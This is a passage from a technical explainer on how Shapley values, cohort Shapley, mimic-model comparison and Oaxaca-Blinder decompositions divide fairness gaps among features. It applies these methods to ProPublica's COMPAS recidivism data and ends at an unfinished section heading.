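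The argument for crediting unused features is that models can discriminate through proxies. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give the example of redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain neighborhoods, often because of who lived there. A lender can redline without recording anyone's race. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, give a more practical reason. Suppose a college records two course scores that are always identical and related to gender, and admits students on the first score alone. Independent fill-in attributes the disparity only to the first score. If the admissions committee responds by dropping that score and retraining the model on the second, the disparity stays the same. Dutta and colleagues' alternative measure, which uses only the observed data and needs no access to the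 model, attributes the disparity equally to the two scores.

That is a good reason to credit the second score, but a weaker one to credit race. The prediction gap compares the average prediction for each race, so conditioning on race alone reproduces the whole gap for any model. Race is therefore assigned the full gap in every feature ordering that puts it first, even if the model doesn't use it as an input. This makes a positive conditional share for race poor evidence about how the model works.

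Conditional shares also depend on which columns the auditor includes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show this with a duplicated feature. Suppose everyone in A lives in one neighborhood and everyone in B in another, and the auditor adds neighborhood to the running example. The model doesn't use neighborhood, so its predictions stay the same. But three features now each reproduce the whole gap, so each gets 0.027. The share of priors was 0.040 before neighborhood was added. With independent fill-in, neighborhood gets zero and the other shares don't change.

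Independent fill-in has a different weakness. It creates people who couldn't exist. If a model uses both current age and age at first arrest, the auditor may ask it for a prediction about a 20-year-old who was first arrested at 35. The training data contains no such case, so the prediction may be arbitrary, but it still affects the attributions. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this by building models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on invented records, so that the attributions look fair. Cohort Shapley, the method Mase, Owen and Seiler applied to COMPAS, avoids the problem by averaging only over real people, which makes it a form of conditioning.

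Chen and colleagues think the choice between independent and conditional attributions should depend on the purpose, and tested this on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and let applicants reset up to ten features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. Predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking, because the conditional one sometimes placed features high that had little effect on the model's predictions. In the second task, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40, since it also gave credit to genes that the model did not use because it used correlated ones instead.

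The loan task is the closer match for an auditor who wants to know how a particular model produces its prediction gap, and independent fill-in is the better default. Conditioning is more useful for finding possible proxies before retraining, although Chen and colleagues note that simply checking correlations can also find them.

### Proxies and shares that cancel

*Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) attributes the gap directly instead of averaging each person's attributions afterwards. The method divides each prediction by the proportion of people in that person's group, then negates the result for one group. The average over everyone is the prediction gap. In the running example, each group is half the population, so predictions are multiplied by 2 in A and by −2 in B, and the average is 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08. The same approach works for equalized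 odds, a criterion that compares predictions only among people with the same outcome.

One test of the method used US census records and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The prediction gap between men and women was 0.193. Retraining the model with a penalty on any influence of sex reduced the share of the gap attributed to sex to zero, but the gap itself only fell to 0.184, and the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the people in the test data. Marital status and household relationship had become stronger proxies for sex, and their shares had grown. An auditor who looked only at the share for sex would have thought the problem solved, but by efficiency the shares must add up to the gap, so their total shows that most of it remains.

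A small total gap can be misleading too, because the contributions of different features can cancel out. Begley and colleagues trained a correction that removed nearly all of the gap. In the corrected model, marital status still favored one sex, but sex and household relationship almost exactly offset that advantage.

Mougan Navarro (2025) proves in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that groups can have parity in every feature's attributions without having parity in the whole prediction, and vice versa. Parity here is the strict kind, which requires the whole distribution to be the same across groups.

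The second half of the result covers cases like the corrected census model, where the parts differ between groups but add up to the same total. A model that subtracts one coin flip from another, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, illustrates the more surprising first half. Suppose one group contains the people whose two flips match and the other contains everyone else. Each coin is fair in both groups, so each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both. But the model scores everyone in the first group 0 and everyone in the second +1 or −1.

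This can't happen with averages. If every feature's share of the prediction gap is zero, the gap is zero too, and in the coin example both groups do average 0. So for the prediction gap, the practical danger is instead that large shares cancel. Auditors of tools that apply a threshold need to worry about both problems.

Mougan Navarro's solution is to train a second model to guess each person's group from all of that person's attributions together. If it does better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently in some way, even if the totals match. On four prediction tasks with US census data, this test gave almost identical results with independent and conditional fill-in. But the test only measures whether the attributions differ between groups, so it doesn't determine which feature the gap should be attributed to.

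### Groups as players

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies the Shapley value twice. The first stage divides a performance measure for the whole population, relative to random guessing, among the groups. With two groups, the difference between their attributions equals the difference in the measure, so this stage restates the gap. The second stage divides each group's attribution among the features. The framework also includes a statistical test of whether a feature contributes equally to both groups, which is useful because small differences can arise by chance.

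Their example uses the same kind of census task as Begley and colleagues but compares true positive rates, the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies. The rate was about 24 percentage points higher for men. They report this gap as 0.482 because they divide it by the 50% that random guessing would achieve.

| Feature | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.424 | −0.006 | +0.430 |
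| Weekly hours | 0.257 | −0.023 | +0.281 |
| Years of education | 0.181 | 0.114 | +0.067 |
| Marital status | 0.185 | 0.481 | −0.296 |
| Total | 1.047 | 0.565 | +0.482 |

All the differences except the one for education are statistically significant. Age and working hours widen the gap, and marital status narrows it. Begley and colleagues found that marital status widened the gap in their study. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models, inputs and fairness measures, but they show that a feature can widen one gap and narrow another.

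The separate columns for men and women show whether a feature helps both groups or helps one and hurts the other, which a single share can't. Reducing the influence of a feature that helps both groups but helps men more narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. Age and working hours slightly help men and hurt women here, so reducing their influence can narrow the gap while improving results for women.

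The attributions also depend on the choice of the Shapley value. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried four other rules that keep efficiency, symmetry and additivity but not the dummy axiom. One of them, the equal surplus value, gives each feature its contribution when used alone plus an equal share of the remainder. It is much faster to compute, but it nearly doubles the difference for age, to 0.817, and makes the difference for education negative. They resolve disagreements by majority vote among the five rules, which makes the list of significant features more stable but does not determine the size of each contribution.

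### Following causal paths

Some researchers use causal knowledge in place of both kinds of fill-in. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines a feature's contribution by actively setting the feature to its value, and gives zero only to features that affect the prediction neither directly nor through other features. Frye and others instead condition, but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If race influences priors in the running example, race always comes first under this rule and gets the whole +0.08, the opposite of the result from independent fill-in. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the auditor already knows about causes.

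Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, attribute the gap to paths instead of features. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and list every path that can create an association between the protected attribute and the prediction. These include paths through a common cause, which Plecko and Bareinboim's division into causal routes also allows for. They then use a Shapley calculation to divide the gap among the paths.

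In the running example, credit no longer has to be divided between priors and race. If race affects the prediction only through priors, the single path from race to priors to the prediction gets the full +0.08. With more data, an auditor could divide that path further, for example into one path through heavier policing and another through poverty. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about racial differences in COVID-19, where unequal access to care may stem from low income or from food insecurity, and each calls for a different policy.

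Attributing the gap to paths requires a causal graph, which has to come from expert knowledge or from an algorithm that infers it from data. Such algorithms often can't determine which way an arrow points. Pan and colleagues' method accepts graphs with some undirected links, but a missing or wrong link still changes which paths exist and how much of the gap is attributed to each.

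## How is the gap in residuals attributed to input features?

The residual gap of −0.06 in the running example is harder to divide among features than the prediction gap, because a residual depends on a real person's outcome. Most attribution methods for predictions replace some of a person's features and recompute the prediction. Suppose someone in group A has many priors, a prediction of 0.6 and a new arrest. If an auditor changes "many" to "few", the model returns 0.2, but nobody knows whether this person would have had a new arrest with a shorter record. The altered record has no outcome, so it has no residual. With a proprietary tool such as COMPAS, the auditor can't get the new prediction either.

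The auditor has to use recorded outcomes to learn how the errors vary with the features. Mase and colleagues compare eight attribution methods, including several versions of SHAP, and find that only cohort Shapley works with residuals.

### Averaging over people who match

Cohort Shapley needs only a file with each person's features, prediction and outcome. It attributes one target person's residual in four steps:

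1. For each feature, the auditor decides which values count as similar. For a yes-or-no feature, similar means equal.
2. For each set of features, the auditor collects everyone who is similar to the target on all the features in the set. These people are the cohort. For the empty set, the cohort is the whole file.
3. The average residual in the cohort becomes the value of the set.
4. The auditor reveals the target's features one at a time, notes how far the cohort average moves at each step, and averages each feature's movements over all possible orders.

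The last step is to compute the ordinary Shapley value, using cohort averages as v(S). The target always belongs to the cohort, so no cohort is empty, and every average is taken over actual people with observed outcomes.

Here are the cohorts for a person in group A with many priors, with race and priors as the two features:

| Known features | People in cohort | Average outcome | Average prediction | Average residual |
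|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Priors | 100 | 0.54 | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Race | 100 | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Both | 60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

If race comes first, it moves the average residual from −0.03 to −0.06, a change of −0.03. If it comes second, it moves the average from −0.06 to −0.10, a change of −0.04. Race gets the average of these two changes, −0.035. Priors happen to get the same amount, and the two attributions add up to −0.07, the difference between the overall average of −0.03 and the final cohort's average of −0.10.

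The same calculation for the other three kinds of people gives:

| Group and priors | People | Race | Priors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, many | 60 | −0.035 | −0.035 | −0.07 |
| A, few | 40 | −0.015 | +0.045 | +0.03 |
| B, many | 40 | +0.045 | −0.015 | +0.03 |
| B, few | 60 | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.03 |

The attribution to race averages −0.027 in group A and +0.027 in group B, so race's share of the residual gap is −0.054. The attribution to priors averages −0.003 in A and +0.003 in B, for a share of −0.006. Together the two shares make up the whole gap of −0.06.

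### Outcome attribution minus prediction attribution

An auditor can also run cohort Shapley on the outcomes and on the predictions. In every row of the first table above, the average residual equals the average outcome minus the average prediction. The same is then true of every movement between rows, and of the averages of those movements. So for each feature:

residual attribution = outcome attribution − prediction attribution

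This is the additivity axiom at work, and *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* relies on it to connect the three sets of results. In the running example, the shares of the gaps are:

| | Race | Priors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | −0.014 | +0.034 | +0.02 |
| Predictions | +0.040 | +0.040 | +0.08 |
| Residuals | −0.054 | −0.006 | −0.06 |

Priors have nearly the same share in the outcomes as in the predictions, so little of the residual gap is attributed to them. Race's shares in the predictions and the outcomes have opposite signs. Learning that someone belongs to A raises their expected score only because it suggests a longer record. A longer record also raises the expected outcome, but people in A with many priors have fewer new arrests than people in B with many priors, and this second effect is stronger.

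The subtraction is only meaningful if both rows come from the same method. Suppose an auditor used cohort Shapley for the outcomes and independent fill-in for the predictions, which attributes 0 to race and +0.08 to priors. The differences would be −0.014 for race and −0.046 for priors. They still add up to −0.06, but most of the gap has moved from race to priors only because the auditor mixed methods.

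Even with one method, the Shapley calculation favors attributing the gap to race. Once race is known, learning about priors raises the expected residual for some members of a group and lowers it for others, and these changes cancel in the group's average. A feature can therefore get a share of the gap only in orders that put it before race. In the running example, priors account for −0.012 of the gap when they come first and for nothing when they come second, which averages to −0.006. Race accounts for the full −0.06 when it comes first and −0.048 when it comes second.

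### What the share for race means

A share of −0.054 for race means that learning people's race lowers the residual an auditor should expect for members of A by an average of 0.027, toward over-prediction, and raises it by the same amount for members of B. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* calls this "changing knowledge", in contrast to methods that change a model's inputs.

The figure doesn't mean that the model used race, which isn't one of its inputs. It also doesn't mean that race caused anyone's outcome, because the treatment program considered earlier, which only members of A attended, would produce exactly the same arrests and so the same shares. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* adds that the method can't determine whether a particular person's prediction would have been different if they were of another race. It also warns that a missing variable could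 change the size or even the sign of an effect.

Race's share of the residual gap, −0.054, is the average of its contributions when it comes first and when it comes second. The second contribution, −0.048, is more informative because it comes from comparing people with similar records, and it shows that the model's errors still differ by race. The first only restates the gap, as it does with predictions. Reporting both numbers gives readers more information than reporting only the average.

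Leaving race out of the features doesn't solve the problem, because −0.012 would then be attributed to priors and the remaining −0.048 would not be attributed to any feature.

### Bins, thin cohorts and shared credit

Features with many possible values, such as age, need a definition of similarity. An auditor might count ages within two years of each other as similar, but then 26 is similar to both 24 and 28, which aren't similar to each other. Sorting ages into bins avoids this. Mase and colleagues cite work on related statistical problems in which using more than about five bins, or ten for some nonlinear relationships, added little. They concede that bins can seem arbitrary but prefer them to a second opaque model that estimates who resembles whom. With bins, anyone can check whom a person was compared with.

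Wide bins can inflate the share of the gap attributed to race. For example, one bin might hold everyone with five or more priors, and its members from group A might have longer records than those from group B. The auditor can't see that difference in the file, so any effect it has on the errors will look like an effect of race.

Narrow bins and long lists of features cause the opposite problem, because cohorts become so small that they describe individuals instead of patterns. An extreme case is adding each person's case number to the running example as a feature. No two people share a case number, so revealing it shrinks the cohort to one person, and revealing race afterwards changes nothing. Averaged over the six possible orders, the shares become −0.028 for race, −0.028 for the case number and −0.004 for priors, so half of race's earlier share now goes to a column with no information about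 risk.

Correlated features divide the credit for the residual gap as they did for predictions. If the auditor instead adds the neighborhood column that copies race, the shares are again −0.028, −0.028 and −0.004. The shares are also the same if the auditor adds attendance at the treatment program, in the version of the example where the program is the real reason for the lower arrest rate.

| Added column | What it is | Share of added column | Race | Priors |
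|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case number | Irrelevant | −0.028 | −0.028 | −0.004 |
| Neighborhood | A copy of race | −0.028 | −0.028 | −0.004 |
| Program attendance | The actual cause | −0.028 | −0.028 | −0.004 |

So an auditor can't tell from the shares alone whether a feature is a cause, a proxy or noise. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that a protected attribute can look less important than it is when a related feature is also included. As the program case shows, a protected attribute can also keep a large share after the auditor has found the full explanation. Looking at the orders separately helps here, because race adds nothing once program attendance is known. Race also adds nothing after the case number, but the auditor can easily see that those cohorts contain only one person each.

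### Comparing two transparent models

An auditor can fit a simple model to the outcomes and compare it with the tool, instead of averaging over cohorts. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train two models on the same people and features. One, called the mimic model, learns to reproduce the tool's scores, and the other learns to predict the recorded outcomes. Both are additive, meaning each prediction is a sum of contributions from single features and, if needed, pairs of features. The auditor can then subtract a feature's contribution in one model from its contribution in the other.

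With priors and race as features and ordinary least squares as the fitting method, the running example gives:

| | Many priors | Belonging to A |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the outcomes | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Mimic model of the scores | +0.40 | 0 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Having many priors is 20 percentage points more common in A, so this feature's part of the residual gap is −0.05 × 0.20 = −0.01. Race accounts for the other −0.05. These values are close to cohort Shapley's −0.006 and −0.054, although the two methods calculate them differently. The mimic model correctly gives race no weight, since the scores depend only on priors.

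The differences add up to the residual gap here because both models are linear and on the probability scale. Tan and colleagues use more flexible curves and usually work in log-odds, so their differences don't divide the gap into shares. But an auditor can use the curves to see where along a feature's range the tool's predictions depart from the outcomes, for example only at very young ages. Tan and colleagues also compute confidence intervals for the differences, to avoid mistaking noise for a real difference.

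Before comparing the two models, Tan and colleagues transform the risk score to match the scale of the observed outcomes. Otherwise, the models would differ merely because the score and the outcomes are on different scales. For example, the Chicago Police Department used a score from 0 to 500 for the risk of being involved in a shooting, but observed risk hardly changed with the score below 350 and then rose sharply.

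They tested the method on tools whose workings they partly knew. For a simple points rule for weapon searches in New York, the mimic model recovered the correct weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to all other features. For the Chicago score, the police had published 16 features and named the eight that the score used. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and almost none to the rest. The unused features, which include race and sex, were still useful to the outcome model.

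The two models may differ because the tool is too simple, because its developers had few cases of a certain kind, or because it uses a feature missing from the auditor's file. An auditor can look for the cause in the pattern of the differences. For example, at Lending Club, a company that arranges loans between individuals, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later loans. This pattern was much weaker in the company's ratings, and Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated them slowly.

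An auditor can test for missing features by checking whether the two models' errors are correlated. If the tool uses a predictive feature that the auditor lacks, both models should predict poorly for the same people. Of the four tools studied, only COMPAS showed clear evidence of this.

### Explained and unexplained parts

The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which researchers often use to study wage gaps, divides a gap in average outcomes into an explained part, which comes from the groups having different features, and an unexplained part, which comes from different outcomes for people in different groups who have the same features. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published one in 1973.

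No risk model is required. With group B's outcome rates as the reference, the two parts are:

explained part = sum over feature values of (share of A with the value − share of B with the value) × B's rate

unexplained part = sum over feature values of (share of A with the value) × (A's rate − B's rate)

In the running example, the explained part is 0.20 × 0.6 − 0.20 × 0.2 = +0.08. The unexplained part is 0.60 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.06, since the rates for people with few priors are equal. These equal the prediction gap and the residual gap because the model's predictions happen to match B's rates.

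But an auditor could just as well use A's rates as the reference and weight the differences in rates by B's features. The explained part is then 0.20 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 0.2 = +0.06, and the unexplained part is 0.40 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.04. Economists call this dependence on the choice of reference the index number problem.

Several researchers have proposed compromises. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) shows that the main ones all use a weighted average of what a person would get in each group as the reference. The weights can be equal, follow group size, or depend on how common each group is among people with the same features. The economist David Neumark proposed the last version, which amounts to using the pooled rates.

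| Reference | Rate for many priors | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0.60 | +0.080 | −0.060 |
| Group A | 0.50 | +0.060 | −0.040 |
| Equal weights | 0.55 | +0.070 | −0.050 |
| Pooled | 0.54 | +0.068 | −0.048 |

The pooled reference gives −0.048, the same value cohort Shapley assigned to race when race was the second feature revealed. Cohort Shapley implicitly uses a pooled reference because its cohorts include both groups until race is revealed.

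Flachaire and Picard prove that if the difference between the groups is the same at every feature value, the pooled reference always gives a smaller unexplained part than the other standard choices. This may not hold when the difference varies, as it does here between few and many priors, and the pooled −0.048 is larger in size than the −0.040 from group A's rates. Flachaire and Picard also warn against including features that are related to group membership but irrelevant to the outcome. If the auditor adds the neighborhood column that copies race, each pooled rate comes from only one group, and the unexplained part disappears. The references based on a single group fail more obviously, because nobody in B lives in A's neighborhood and there is no rate to compare with.

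Splitting an outcome gap into a prediction gap and a residual gap has the same form as these decompositions, with the model's prediction as the reference. The auditor doesn't have to choose a reference, because the model under audit provides it. The two splits therefore measure different things. The residual gap changes if a developer changes the model, while the unexplained part depends only on the outcomes, the features and the chosen reference.

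### When the reference reverses the conclusion

In the running example, all four references give the same signs, but a small change to the data can make the signs differ. Suppose the rate for people in A with few priors were 0.3 instead of 0.2. With B's rates as the reference, the unexplained part would be −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02, which suggests that A has fewer arrests than its features imply. With A's rates, it would be −0.04 + 0.06 = +0.02, which suggests that A has more.

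Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in records of intensive-care patients. They compared the hospital death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of the data, such as age bands and random halves, and estimated the rates with five kinds of model.

| Model | Subsets with a reversed sign | Reversals significant at the 5% level |
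|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN (pretrained transformer) | 76 | 19 |

One of the reversals occurred among patients with a moderately raised heart rate. In this group, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference but −0.7 points with men as the reference, which made the men's condition appear slightly better than the women's.

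The last column overstates the problem somewhat, because Quintero and colleagues count a reversal as significant if either of the two estimates is significant. In the heart-rate example, the −0.7 could easily be zero. Their proofs are stronger evidence that reversals aren't just noise. Reversals can occur even with unlimited data and a correct linear model, and if the coefficients are equally likely to take any value in a range around zero, the explained part reverses half the time. Real coefficients are less random, since a risk factor for men is usually one for women too. With linear regression, the explained part reversed in only 11 of the 139 subsets.

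They recommend always reporting both references. This is easy to do and most useful with flexible machine-learning models, which had the most reversals.

### Dividing the two parts among features

In a linear model, each feature's share of the explained part is its coefficient in the reference group times the difference between the two groups' averages for that feature. Its share of the unexplained part is the difference between the groups' coefficients times the feature's average in the other group. For more complicated models, an auditor could use a method that breaks any formula into separate terms for each feature, but Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) show in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* that two popular choices, functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects, can misattribute the gap even in very simple cases.

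The error is easiest to see with functional ANOVA, which writes a formula as an average plus terms centered on zero. Suppose the outcome rates in the running example were 0.6 and 0.2 in both groups, so that priors had the same relationship to arrests in each.

| | Average | Term for many priors | Term for few priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.44 | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| Group B | 0.36 | +0.24 | −0.16 |
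| A minus B | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The terms for priors differ by 0.08 only because they are measured from different group averages. Comparing the terms would wrongly suggest that priors affect the two groups differently, when the groups differ only in how many people have long records. The total unexplained part is still correctly zero because the false −0.08 cancels the +0.08 in the averages, but the breakdown would mislead an auditor.

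Quintero and colleagues prove that for categorical features, under some smoothness conditions, a decomposition avoids this error in all cases only if its terms don't depend on how common each feature value is. Using the same fixed frequencies for both groups would meet this requirement, but those frequencies may include combinations of feature values that no real person could have, as independent fill-in does.

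Koh (2026) proposes a two-stage Shapley calculation in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*. The first stage averages the results from the two reference groups. In the running example, this gives an explained part of +0.07 and an unexplained part of −0.05. The second stage divides the explained part among the features by switching them one at a time from a group B person's values to a group A person's values.

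Partway through the switching, the record combines features from two people, and the result can depend on who is paired with whom. Koh chooses the pairing that makes the paired people as similar as possible overall. If the two groups have identical features, everyone is paired with an exact match, so each hybrid record matches a real person. Otherwise, some hybrids may still be unrealistic. The pairing never changes the two totals, and it affects the features' shares only if the features interact in the average of the two groups' models.

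Quintero and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that averaging the references can hide disagreement between them. In the modified example, the values for the two references are −0.02 and +0.02, which average to zero.

A larger limitation for an audit of residuals is that Koh's method divides only the explained part of the gap among features and leaves the unexplained part whole. When Koh uses 53 kinds of gut bacteria to explain the gap in body mass index between men in the UK and the US, the unexplained part is 81% of the gap. Koh notes that this part also reflects differences in age, diet and physical activity, which weren't among the features, and calls the results descriptive rather than causal.

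## What does the split show for the COMPAS recidivism scores?

Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells COMPAS to courts and other justice agencies. Defendants answer a questionnaire at the jail, and the software produces scores from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched these people to later criminal records by name and date of birth. It kept only people scored before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines the outcome as a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing.

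ProPublica treated every score above 4 as a prediction of rearrest. Among people with no new arrest, the tool had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants of both races went on to have new arrests at similar rates. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also found no racial bias in the same data. ProPublica answered that the tool looks very different to the people it wrongly classifies. Both sides had their figures right. When base rates differ, a score generally can't give both groups the same error rates and also the same rearrest rate among flagged defendants.

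### Attributing the gaps to race

Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley to the 5,278 defendants in the file, of whom 3,175 are Black and 2,103 are White. They counted scores of 5 to 10 as a prediction of 1 and lower scores as 0. Their five features are race, sex, age in three bins, prior arrests in five bins, and whether the current charge is a felony. These features allow 120 combinations, with an average of 44 people in each. Five features have only 32 subsets, so the attributions are easy to calculate exactly.

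The remaining uncertainty is about whether other defendants would have given similar results. Mase and colleagues estimated it with a Bayesian bootstrap. They gave every defendant a random weight, recalculated the attributions, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how much the results varied.

These are the average attributions to race in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Black minus White |
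|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | +0.067 | −0.101 | +0.168 |
| Outcomes | +0.032 | −0.048 | +0.080 |
| Residuals | −0.035 | +0.054 | −0.089 |

Learning that a defendant is Black raises the expected prediction by 6.7 percentage points but the expected rate of new arrests by only 3.2. The residual attribution is the second number minus the first, or −3.5 points. Learning that a defendant is White lowers the expected prediction about twice as much as the expected arrest rate. In the bootstrap, the residual attributions were significantly negative for Black defendants and significantly positive for White defendants, and this held for men and women separately.

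For predictions, the attribution to race was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant. The two groups' attributions overlap slightly for outcomes. Race also matters less among women. It raises the expected prediction by 7.2 points for Black men and 4.5 for Black women, and lowers it by 11.2 for White men and 6.5 for White women.

*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* also attributes false alarms and missed cases separately. Learning that a defendant is Black raises the chance of a false alarm by 2.2 points and lowers the chance of a missed case by 1.4. Both changes lower the residual, and together they make up its attribution to race of about −3.5 points. For White defendants, the chance of a false alarm falls by 3.3 points and the chance of a missed case rises by 2.1. False alarms therefore contribute more than missed cases to race's share of the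 residual gap.

The attributions to all five features add up to the whole gap between Black and White defendants. The published averages have three decimals, so the sums may be off by a few thousandths.

| Feature | Predictions | Outcomes | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.168 | +0.080 | −0.089 |
| Prior arrests | +0.040 | +0.030 | −0.011 |
| Age | +0.030 | +0.017 | −0.013 |
| Felony charge | +0.007 | +0.005 | −0.002 |
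| Sex | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.002 |
| Whole gap | +0.246 | +0.135 | −0.113 |

Race has by far the largest share in every column, although COMPAS doesn't use it as an input. Part of this is automatic, because race receives the whole gap in any order that puts it first. With five features, race comes first in a fifth of the orders, which accounts for −0.023 of its −0.089 share of the residual gap. In the other orders, race contributes −0.083 on average. So most of its share comes from comparing people who already match on at least one other feature.

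### Sex has a small prediction attribution and a large residual one

The results for sex are quite different:

| Attribution to sex | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Outcomes | −0.085 | +0.021 |
| Residuals | −0.083 | +0.020 |

Learning that a defendant is a woman lowers the expected rate of new arrests by 8.5 points but hardly changes the expected prediction. The residuals show that the tool over-predicts for women because its predictions mostly don't reflect this difference. An auditor who attributed only the predictions would wrongly conclude that sex doesn't matter here.

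With all five features added up, the tool flags women 4.5 points less often than men, mostly because women have fewer prior arrests. But women's rate of new arrests is 13.7 points lower, which leaves a residual gap of about −9 points. So the predictions understate the difference between the sexes but exaggerate the difference between the races.

The average of −0.002 for predictions also combines two larger effects that cancel. Being a woman raises the expected prediction by 2.5 points for White defendants and lowers it by 2.5 points for Black defendants. It lowers the expected arrest rate by 5.8 points for White defendants and 10.7 points for Black defendants, so the residual attribution is −0.083 in both groups.

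ProPublica had noticed the problem in 2016. Among people rated high risk, an estimated 47.5% of women had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Women were also 19% more likely than men to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, race, criminal record, charge and rearrest. Northpointe offers a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

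### A mistake in the published averages

*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* and the later article by Mase and colleagues both give −0.035 and +0.054 as the average residuals of Black and White defendants. These are actually the attributions to race. Flores and colleagues published counts for the same 5,278 people with the same cut between low and medium scores, so it is possible to calculate the average residuals directly:

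| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,175 | 2,103 |
| Flagged | 1,829 (57.6%) | 696 (33.1%) |
| New arrest | 1,661 (52.3%) | 822 (39.1%) |
| Missed cases | 473 | 408 |
| False alarms | 641 | 282 |
| Average residual | −0.053 | +0.060 |

For Black defendants, the average residual is (473 − 641)/3,175, or −0.053. For White defendants it is (408 − 282)/2,103, or +0.060.

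Summed over the five features, the attributions are −0.044 for Black defendants and +0.069 for White defendants. These sums are relative to the average residual of everyone in the file, which is −0.008 because the tool flagged 42 more people than had new arrests. Adding −0.008 to each sum gives −0.052 and +0.061, which match the direct calculation from the counts above, apart from rounding.

The mistake doesn't affect the attributions, but subtracting the two published averages gives a residual gap of −0.089. The correct value is −0.113, because the counts give a prediction gap of +0.245 and an outcome gap of +0.132. ProPublica's error rates come from a somewhat larger sample of 7,214 people, and its counts for Black and White defendants give nearly the same gaps: +0.24 for predictions, +0.12 for outcomes and −0.12 for residuals.

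### How much of the residual gap comes from the cut?

Coding a medium score as a prediction of 1 treats rearrest as certain. Flores and colleagues object that COMPAS was meant to indicate how likely rearrest is, not to make absolute predictions. Rounding scores to 0 or 1 can create a residual gap by itself, as the earlier example with a calibrated score showed.

The published counts are detailed enough to test this. Across both races, 32% of people with low scores were arrested again, compared with 55% of those with medium scores and 75% of those with high scores. An auditor can use these rates as the predictions instead of 0 and 1. The outcomes stay the same in every row below.

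| Prediction | Prediction gap | Residual gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for medium or high, 0 for low | +0.245 | −0.113 | +0.132 |
| 1 for high, 0 for medium or low | +0.160 | −0.028 | +0.132 |
| 0.63 for medium or high, 0.32 for low | +0.077 | +0.055 | +0.132 |
| 0.75 for high, 0.55 for medium, 0.32 for low | +0.088 | +0.044 | +0.132 |

Using observed rates as predictions changes the residual gap from −0.113 to +0.044. Black defendants then have slightly more new arrests than predicted for their risk category, and White defendants slightly fewer. The cut at decile 5 therefore explains the entire negative residual gap, since it shifts the gap by −0.157.

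The residual gap becomes negative because the calls round a risk of 63% up to 1 and a risk of 32% down to 0, and the tool flags a much larger share of Black defendants. Merging the medium and high categories isn't the cause, since the third row also merges them and its residual gap is positive.

The yes-or-no analysis is still relevant if a court detains everyone with a score above 4, because false alarms then have consequences. But neither that analysis nor the cohort Shapley result for race, which uses the same 1s and 0s, shows that COMPAS scores overstate the risk of Black defendants. The published counts don't include age or prior arrests, so they can't show what race's share would be with observed rates as predictions. In the orders that put race first, however, its contribution would be the new gap of +0.044.

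### Tests on the full score

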